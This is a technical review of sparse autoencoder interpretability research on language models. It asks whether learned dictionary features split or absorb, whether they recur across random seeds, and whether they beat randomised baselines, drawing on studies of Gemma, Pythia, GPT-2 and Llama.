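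Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption on the first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries with 65,536 features and an average of 40 active. They used probes to find the directions that carry first-letter information, then counted how often the matching features failed to activate and a narrower one activated instead. The rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one feature per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK dictionary, but explained slightly less of the variance (70 per cent compared with 72). Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the defects are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limits.

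This is good evidence that researchers can avoid particular defects. It also confirms how much the features depend on the objective, since general features appeared because the training required them. The team had to choose the nested sizes, and first letters have a known right answer that most concepts lack. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting keeps the early features general but does not guarantee that the same ones will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

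### Too few active features

According to the atomic theory, which holds that models have a unique set of elementary features, splitting results from badly chosen sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) supports this with artificial data in which 11 true features were active on average. A dictionary with 11 active features learned them exactly. With 5, it mixed features that tend to occur together, and the error affected every entry. With 18, it still learned many correctly. But Lamsiyah and colleagues report another experiment on artificial data in which a TopK dictionary recovered 98.4 per cent of the true features with 20 active and only 23.4 per cent with 50.

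Peng and colleagues call the mixtures "molecules". One feature in their 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The widest dictionary had separate features for these three topics. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is also a molecule. It lies close to features for Alcatraz and other San Francisco places, perhaps because all of these features share a part that represents the area.

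If features belong partly to the dictionary, directions for related concepts should move apart when the dictionary has enough room. Among 22 Gemini features for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity between pairs fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. The larger dictionary could also use twice as many features per text, so width may not have caused the drop. The theory allows for either explanation.

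### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides partly measure different things. Leask and colleagues measure how much of the larger dictionary is new, while Peng and colleagues measure how much of the smaller one survives. The 73 per cent of features that persisted from the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary amount to fewer than 3,000, or about 2 per cent of the widest dictionary. Most of a small dictionary's features can therefore persist even when the dictionary is very incomplete, as the atomic theory predicts.

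Both teams also relied mainly on the similarity of directions. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and identical activity. If a feature splits into four equal parts that keep its direction but are active on different inputs, each part has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original but an activity similarity of only 0.5, so matching directions can hide a split. This probably does not invalidate either team's result, because the two measures agreed closely for similar directions in the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, and Peng and colleagues checked activity as well. Neither team compared the effects of matched features on the model's output, which can also differ.

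The dictionaries were also very different. Those for GPT-2 had an L1 penalty, and the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44 as the width grew 128-fold. The atomic theory would predict compounds under such tight limits. Peng and colleagues used TopK, which does not penalise total activity, so "dog" and "labrador" can both be active without extra penalty if they fit within the limit on active features. Dorrell's result therefore does not rule out the return of general features in the wide TopK dictionaries.

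The real conflict is about dictionaries that are wide and can also use enough features at once. Leask and colleagues doubt that widening a dictionary will lead to a canonical set, because wider dictionaries form more compounds. Peng and colleagues expect the compounds to break up into parts that persist. In the blue square example, the outcome depends on how colour and shape vary. If each is only present or absent, nine compound features give the sparsest description. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, the compounds are no longer enough, as in the punctuation example, and separate features work better.

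Researchers could test this by training a series of residual-stream dictionaries with increasing width and more active features, then decomposing each one with a second dictionary, as Leask and colleagues did. If the atomic theory is correct, each dictionary in the series should be less decomposable than the one before.

### A useful decomposition without special status

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying dictionaries of several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. This treats a dictionary rather like a histogram, whose bars depend on the chosen bin width but still describe real data.

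Under the pragmatic reading, the number of features in a dictionary no longer indicates how many concepts a model has. Researchers also can't certify a model as safe by listing all its features and checking each one, as some have proposed, because a dictionary may lack a "deception" feature simply due to its width or architecture.

Accepting this view also means giving up the assumption that a feature-based explanation describes the steps of the model's own computation. Someone with a dictionary of animals could detect when the drawing network was about to draw a giraffe, and could make it draw one, but would have no reason to expect that it could draw a unicorn.

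## Do features recur when only the random seed changes?

Anyone who claims that a feature belongs to the model, and not just that a dictionary is useful, has to show that the feature does not depend on arbitrary choices. The seed is the most arbitrary of these choices because it carries no information about the language model. Researchers have therefore trained groups of dictionaries that differ only in the seed. Their estimates of the share of features that recur range from 30 to more than 90 per cent, partly because researchers count recurring features in different ways.

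### Matching features across runs

Features have no natural order, so the first feature in one run may correspond to the nine-thousandth in another. To pair them up, researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose that runs A and B each learn three features, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
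| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of A with the most similar feature of B, so A1 and A2 are both paired with B1. One-to-one matching uses each feature of B only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which here is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, two of A's features recur under nearest-neighbour matching but only one does under one-to-one matching. The choice matters less in real dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a 98 per cent overlap between the recurring features identified by the two methods.

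Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use no threshold. They report the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $m$ features each:

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

In the example, the average similarity is (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.40)/3, or 0.65, but only a third of the features clear the threshold, so this average does not mean that 65 per cent of features recur.

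With more than two runs, each feature can have its own reappearance rate. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one run as the anchor and count how many of the $N$ other runs contain a match for its feature $i$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

If the best similarities for A1 in four other runs are 0.95, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.68, its rate is 3/4, because the 0.68 is treated as an absence. The average rate over a dictionary gives the share of features that should recur in another run, but it hides how the features differ. Four features with rates of 1, 1, 1 and 0 have the same average as four features that each have a rate of 3/4.

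### Thirty per cent or three quarters

Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter rule. They match the features of two dictionaries twice, once by the decoder's directions and once by the encoder's weight vectors $w_i$, which determine what activates each feature. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. By this rule, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, for the output of a feedforward network in one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent.

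Adding runs gave more features a partner, but slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one run still had no partner in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some never would. Several of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in another run, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short fragments inside longer words.

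Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. On average, about 75 per cent of the features in one run reappeared in another, compared with 30 per cent for the Llama dictionaries. Both figures can be right, because the Llama dictionaries were eight times as wide and described a different part of a much larger model, and their features also had to match on their encoders to count as shared. Paulo and Belrose found less sharing as they increased either the width or the number of active features, and more with longer training. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two studies.

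How often a feature is active is probably part of the explanation, since wide dictionaries have room for more rare features. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between matched features that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 between those active more than about 27,000 times. But many of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched features were active more often than features that recurred in every run.

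Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of about 0.80 with their best TopK dictionaries. They had searched for the settings that gave the most agreement, so this figure is attainable rather than typical. Matched features with higher similarity also tended to be closer in meaning. When a language model rated how alike the descriptions of matched features were, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. In an earlier version of the paper, *Position* (2025), Song and colleagues reply to Paulo and Belrose that even a merely pragmatic decomposition is worth more to science if its parts are stable.

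### Whether TopK helps or hurts

The two teams disagree about which architecture is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. They suspect that TopK's abrupt cutoff creates additional local optima. Song and colleagues compared seven designs and found that TopK and BatchTopK had the highest agreement across seeds. They also proved a uniqueness theorem for TopK dictionaries, similar to the one behind the atomic theory. Their theorem requires exact reconstruction, which no real dictionary achieves, and does not cover ReLU.

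Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 per cent.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
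| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's, although the ReLU dictionary may be more stable partly because it describes less of the activation. They do not explain why Song and colleagues found the opposite, and that conflict remains unresolved. Song and colleagues averaged over all features, and many features in their ReLU dictionary were hardly ever active, which lowered its score. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Ablating Archetypes* that Paulo and Belrose have also suggested that different numbers of dead features explain part of the conflict.

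### What stable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether stable features, the ones that recur across seeds, matter more than unstable ones by removing some of each from the dictionary's reconstruction. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the edited reconstruction replaced the original activation.

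The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. GPT-5 could tell from a description alone which group a feature belonged to, with 88 per cent accuracy. Instability is therefore concentrated in features for word fragments, punctuation and capital letters.

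Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. These features may still be important despite their low average effect on prediction. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups or languages with little text may be among the least consistent, and researchers who keep only features that recur could overlook them.

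### A shared space without shared features

Two dictionaries can span the same part of the activation space even if none of their features match. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Each set consists of perpendicular directions of length 1, and both span the same three-dimensional space. But every similarity between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so none reaches 0.7 and all the reappearance rates are zero.

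Gerasimov and colleagues argue that something similar happens in GPT-2. The unstable features in one run occupied the equivalent of 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. The subspace that best fitted the unstable features of one run fitted those of other runs almost as well. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so 60 per cent is about 460, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60 per cent of the variance of randomly chosen directions. The unstable features therefore share a broad region, which is a much less specific finding than if they shared a few axes.

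Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true directions pointed anywhere in the space, and another 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding several concepts into few dimensions is therefore enough to cause seed dependence, though the researchers acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

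### Runs that begin in the same place

Agreement between runs at the end of training is evidence only if the runs could have disagreed. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed a dictionary design for vision models in which each direction must stay close to a weighted average of representative data points. These dictionaries agreed more across runs, but Brzozowski and Chung traced the agreement to the initialization rather than the constraint. The representative points were the centres of clusters in the activations, and every run used the same centres as its starting directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training started.

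Brzozowski and Chung separated the design from the starting point. They measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between matched directions, so lower values mean more agreement:

| Design | Starting directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2, a vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centres | 0.170 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary TopK | Shared cluster centres | 0.112 | 0.068 |

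An ordinary dictionary with the shared start was the most stable of all, so the archetypal constraint did not produce the agreement. The team then gave archetypal dictionaries different random starts on Pythia and tracked the distance between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the other run. Over 50 million tokens, that distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 for archetypal dictionaries and to about 0.17 for ordinary TopK dictionaries. These tests used one layer of one language model and images of rabbits, with the original settings, so the constraint might help elsewhere.

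Brzozowski and Chung use this case to draw a general distinction between stability and stabilization. Runs are stable if they agree at the end of training, which researchers can guarantee by giving them the same starting point. Stabilization means that runs converge from different starting points, and only this shows that the data lead them towards a common answer. Plotting the distance between runs throughout training distinguishes the two.

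Researchers can easily miss that dictionaries share a starting seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Another team had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and its success probably depended on the shared seed. Runs can also share the order of the training text. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept that order fixed, while the archetypal study varied it but fixed the starting directions, so none of the four varied both.

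Cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when the activations lie far from zero. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) differ only in the second number, and their similarity is 0.98 because the 10 they share dominates both. If the average activation is (10, 0), subtracting it turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. For the cluster centres in Pythia, subtracting the average lowered the mean similarity between different centres from 0.362 to 0.002. Any method that keeps its directions near the average will therefore look more stable than it is, unless the researcher subtracts the average from the activations first.

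Constraining training can improve real convergence, however. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to satisfy $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$, which removes some of the freedom that lets runs differ. Dictionaries trained this way for Gemma 2 2B with different seeds were closer to each other than ordinary dictionaries were.

### Good scores before reproducible features

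A dictionary can perform well long before its features stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on small amounts of text and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table separates features whose encoder and decoder are matched to the same reference feature from those that also meet Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

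| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Over the same range, reconstruction was already close to the reference, and description-quality scores rose in some settings and fell in others. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found the same gap in a small arithmetic transformer. Reconstruction stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than a thousand passes.

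Some of the early agreement in the "same partner" figures may come from both runs starting with the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the feature has the same serial number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be extremely unlikely unless the runs shared their initial weights. The rise in strict matches is harder to explain this way, because a common start helps most when training has barely begun.

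### Crowded features recur more

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for ways to predict a feature's stability from a single run. They trained TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M with three seeds. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded 82 per cent of the time, but more frequently active only 61 per cent of the time.

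The team had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. The result could have been an artefact of matching, since a feature in a crowded region is more likely to have some neighbour in the other run that clears 0.7, even if it is the wrong one. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared activity on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched features and at most 0.03 for the next-closest candidate, so the matches were usually the same feature. Crowding alone therefore does not explain why some features fail to recur, but this does not refute the shared-subspace account of those failures.

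Sparsity affected stability even more in these dictionaries. The share of stable features was 64 per cent with 64 features active per token, 56 per cent with 128, and 3.4 per cent with 256. Most features were dead at 256, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

### The same direction with a different effect

Features that match can still do different things to the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output, then separately removed its partner from another run and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error, summed over many images, is

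$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if this is at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first. In three combinations of encoder, layer and width, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners.

Many of the failures were poor matches forced by the one-to-one rule. But even among pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, only 59, 79 and 89 per cent passed. A researcher who names a feature in one dictionary and ablates its match in another may therefore get a different result.

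For features that lacked a good match, Li also substituted the best weighted combination of all the features in the other dictionary. In each of the three settings, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 substitutions passed. A second dictionary may span the same space and still have no set of features that is active at the right moments. If language models behave the same way, researchers may be unable to rebuild an unstable feature from another run even when the subspace recurs.

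### What recurrence supports

If a feature reappears when training starts from different weights, and is active on the same tokens, a researcher can rule out an accident of initialisation. If ablating it also has the same effect, the evidence also covers what the feature does in the model. So that others can check these claims, researchers need to report the rule they used to match features, which sources of randomness they varied, and the stability score that Barez and colleagues recommend publishing alongside reconstruction error.

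Sometimes no single feature recurs across seeds, but a subspace does. The researcher can then say that the model's activations vary within that subspace, and can test the effect of removing all of it. This recurrence would not support labeling one feature inside the subspace "deception", because another run would divide the subspace differently.

A feature can closely match a true direction and still fail to recur in another run, so failure to recur is limited evidence against it. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on artificial data with 80 true directions. The average similarity to the true directions was 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was 0.77. Because there were more features than directions, each run had several good candidates for the same direction, and different runs ended up with different ones.

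Recurrence also cannot reveal a mistake common to every run, since all the runs share the same activations and objective. For the network that draws animals from fifty attributes, the objective favours one feature per animal whatever the starting weights. A giraffe feature could therefore appear in all 96 runs even though the network does not use such a unit in its computation.

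## Do random dictionaries pass the same tests?

A feature can recur under every seed and still be an artefact. Passing a test is evidence that a feature is real only if artefacts pass less often than real features do. To measure how often artefacts pass, researchers can create them deliberately by randomising part of the model or the dictionary, then run the same test.

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights, in which a simple probe on the activations predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. That correction removes the weak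 chance correlations in this example, but other false findings survive because the random network still receives real words. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations whatever the weights are, so a probe can distinguish them.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomised copies of it. Twenty copies can be enough, because if the trained network beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Researchers can also keep the trained embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) and randomise everything else, to test whether the information was already there before the first layer.

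### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each model: one with all weights replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, one that kept the trained embeddings, and one with the weights Pythia had before training. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random starting vector every time it occurred.

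The team then scored automated descriptions of 100 features from each dictionary. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower. The small-model result fits a 2023 finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

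One likely reason is that random weights preserve sparse structure. Suppose a token's starting vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sum of different directions with the same sparse activities $z$. A dictionary can find these directions even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with a ReLU made some data easier to describe sparsely than it was before. They do not know which effect matters more in Pythia.

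The features themselves were different, however. In one randomised network a layer-24 feature was active on the word "tasks", and a layer-12 feature was active on "small". The team measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the randomised ones it stayed low. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Word features are easy to describe and to predict, so they raise a dictionary's average score without showing that the model has learned anything.

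### Freezing part of the dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary and left the language model unchanged. They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Each data point was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. Their dictionaries also had 3,200 features with about 20 active, so the width and sparsity matched the data.

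When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real dictionaries, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the directions, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

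This test was unusually crowded. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 19 other active directions add noise of about 0.44 to the reading of a direction whose own strength is about 1. With 160 random directions active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the noise would be about 0.26. But TopK succeeded with equally common directions, so the crowding did not make recovery impossible.

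For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They made three partly random versions:

- Frozen decoder: each feature's direction $d_i$ stays at its random starting value, but the encoder can still learn when to use it. This removes the learned directions.
- Frozen encoder: each encoder vector $w_i$ stays random, while the activation threshold and the direction are learned. This removes the learned choice of what a feature responds to.
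- Soft-frozen decoder: directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This removes only large changes of direction.

The team then ran the usual tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept from other text and measures how well it classifies new examples. Causal editing replaces some of the feature activities for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active features, averaged over three seeds:

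| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The trained dictionary scored 0.90 on automated descriptions, and the best partly random one scored 0.87. Results were similar for TopK dictionaries, even though they had done very well on the artificial data.

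The main comparisons (0.87 against 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72, and 0.73 against 0.72) use whichever frozen version did best on each test. No single version matched the trained dictionary on every test. The frozen decoder did well at probing but poorly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well at editing but poorly at probing. The team drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they were not entirely arbitrary. When the team drew directions uniformly instead, the variance explained fell to 0.43 and the probing score to 0.67.

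The scales also make some gaps look smaller than they are. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder gained about a quarter as much as the trained dictionary. In layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, scores hardly differed between dictionaries. One frozen JumpReLU dictionary explained none of the variance but still scored 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the trained one.

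Small gaps in score can also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated common tests five times on one dictionary for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the tests' random choices. Two single runs of one-feature probing had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable, so a gap of 0.03 could be chance. For automated descriptions the threshold was 0.016, so the gap of 0.03 is probably real. In Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, the trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore usually helps on these tests, though often by less than one would expect if high scores showed that features were real.

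### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results and is the hardest to interpret. A direction at the limit of what the constraint allows can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1, which training is free to choose. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. They conclude that the dictionary must be combining nearly random directions efficiently. But a feature can have a similarity of almost 0.6 with a true direction and stay within the constraint. By chance, two directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.02.

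The team also tried stricter limits. Even at 0.95, the learned part can have a length of 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, while probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. These dictionaries show that good scores don't require accurate directions, but the scores may still depend partly on learned directions.

The encoder can also learn in both decoder-frozen versions. Automated descriptions depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so these dictionaries' high description scores are not surprising. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for that test, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. Some of those features still count against treating a convincing description as proof, because nobody trained the encoder to detect the concepts they describe.

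Comparing features across seeds would reveal the frozen decoders, because two random directions almost never match. Even if two soft-frozen features learned the same $u$ from different starts, their similarity would be only about 0.36, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. Li ran a related baseline on vision encoders, pairing features from trained dictionaries with features from dictionaries whose directions had stayed random. In each of three settings, none of the 3,200 pairs passed the ablation test, so random directions don't explain the pairs of trained features that did pass.

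### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

Researchers can compare a chosen feature with others picked at random from the same dictionary instead of building a random dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (ICML 2026) does this for a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by stock-index option prices. The usual methods produced five families of concepts that were stable across seeds, including interest rates, the level of the index, and moneyness (how far an option's agreed price is from the current price).

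The researchers then changed the activity of individual features and measured how much the forecast moved. Moneyness features had 4.49 times the effect of randomly chosen ones. The other four families had no more effect than random features, although probes could recover several of the corresponding quantities from the dictionary. Relying on stability across seeds and probe success would therefore have misled the researchers about which concepts affected the forecast most.

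The paper concludes that the concepts a dictionary encodes and those a model uses are distinct populations. The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the random features were also learned features, and some of them probably affect the forecast. A family that only matches this baseline has an ordinary effect rather than none. One of the four, the recent skew in option prices, had more effect in combination with moneyness than random pairs of features did (p = 0.03), so testing features one at a time can miss some uses.

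### Knockoffs

A dictionary with 32,768 features would produce about 1,600 correlations with any label by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this using knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but the procedure that creates it never looks at the labels. A classifier then receives both, and each feature gets the score

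$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives the knockoff. For an irrelevant feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant ones are at or above $t$. To keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10 per cent, the method uses the smallest $t$ for which

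$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a Gaussian distribution, although feature activities are never negative and are often exactly zero. Keeping only the most active features also excluded rare ones, and the experiment covered one layer, one task and one seed. Enkhbayar describes the other 75 per cent of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but they may be unrelated to sentiment. A feature that accurately detects commas, for example, should fail this test.

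Knockoffs also guard only against chance correlations. A random projection that carried real information about sentiment could pass, so a feature from a frozen-encoder dictionary could be a true discovery by this method. Passing therefore shows only that the feature is associated with the label.

### What the baselines count against

Defenders of dictionaries point out that a random direction can still reflect real structure. A random projection of an activation depends on everything in that activation, and among 73,728 random projections, a few will separate French from English fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues instead conclude from this that a large dictionary can score well through size alone. Both points are right. A random feature that separates the languages is good evidence that the information is present in the model, but no evidence that the model has a unit for it.

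Averages can also hide good features, because two dictionaries may have the same mean score when one consists of word detectors and the other includes features for abstract ideas. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of Heap and colleagues' result, one researcher attributes the similar scores to single-token features and says that a random network would not produce, for example, a feature that tracks position in the text. This is a good reason not to dismiss the Golden Gate Bridge feature because of an average score. But researchers usually show the best examples from a very large dictionary, so the fair comparison is with the best examples from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues looked at some of the best features in their soft-frozen and frozen-encoder dictionaries and found ones for future deadlines and for kindness in people.

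A third reply is that the results discredit the tests more than the features. Korznikov and colleagues say much the same, calling their work a critique of evaluation and not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Chanin supports this reply with an independent finding that, at some settings, two standard tests gave dictionaries lower scores the longer they trained. The reply is convincing, but defenders who use it can no longer cite high scores on those tests as evidence that the features are real.

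Researchers have tried random baselines on some kinds of evidence far more than on others:

| Evidence | Random baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Frozen dictionaries | Trained dictionaries clearly better |
| Automated descriptions | Randomised Pythia models; frozen dictionaries | Similar averages, except with a frozen encoder |
| Sparse probing | Frozen dictionaries | Small gaps, many within noise |
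| Causal editing | Frozen dictionaries | Soft-frozen version equal in one layer; little separation in others |
| Activity spread over many tokens | Randomised Pythia models | Trained models differ in later layers |
| Same ablation effect across seeds | Random directions, in vision encoders | No random pair passes |
| Effect of changing one feature | Random features, in a forecasting network | One family in five stands out |

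Two important comparisons are missing from these experiments. Heap and colleagues did not match features between dictionaries trained with different seeds on the same randomised network. Features for single words would probably recur there, because each word would have the same vector in every run. If so, recurrence would show that a feature reflects regularities in the activations, but not that the model learned the concept. Peng and colleagues compared features shared between texts against principal components, but a randomised embedding model would have tested more strictly whether persistent features come from training.

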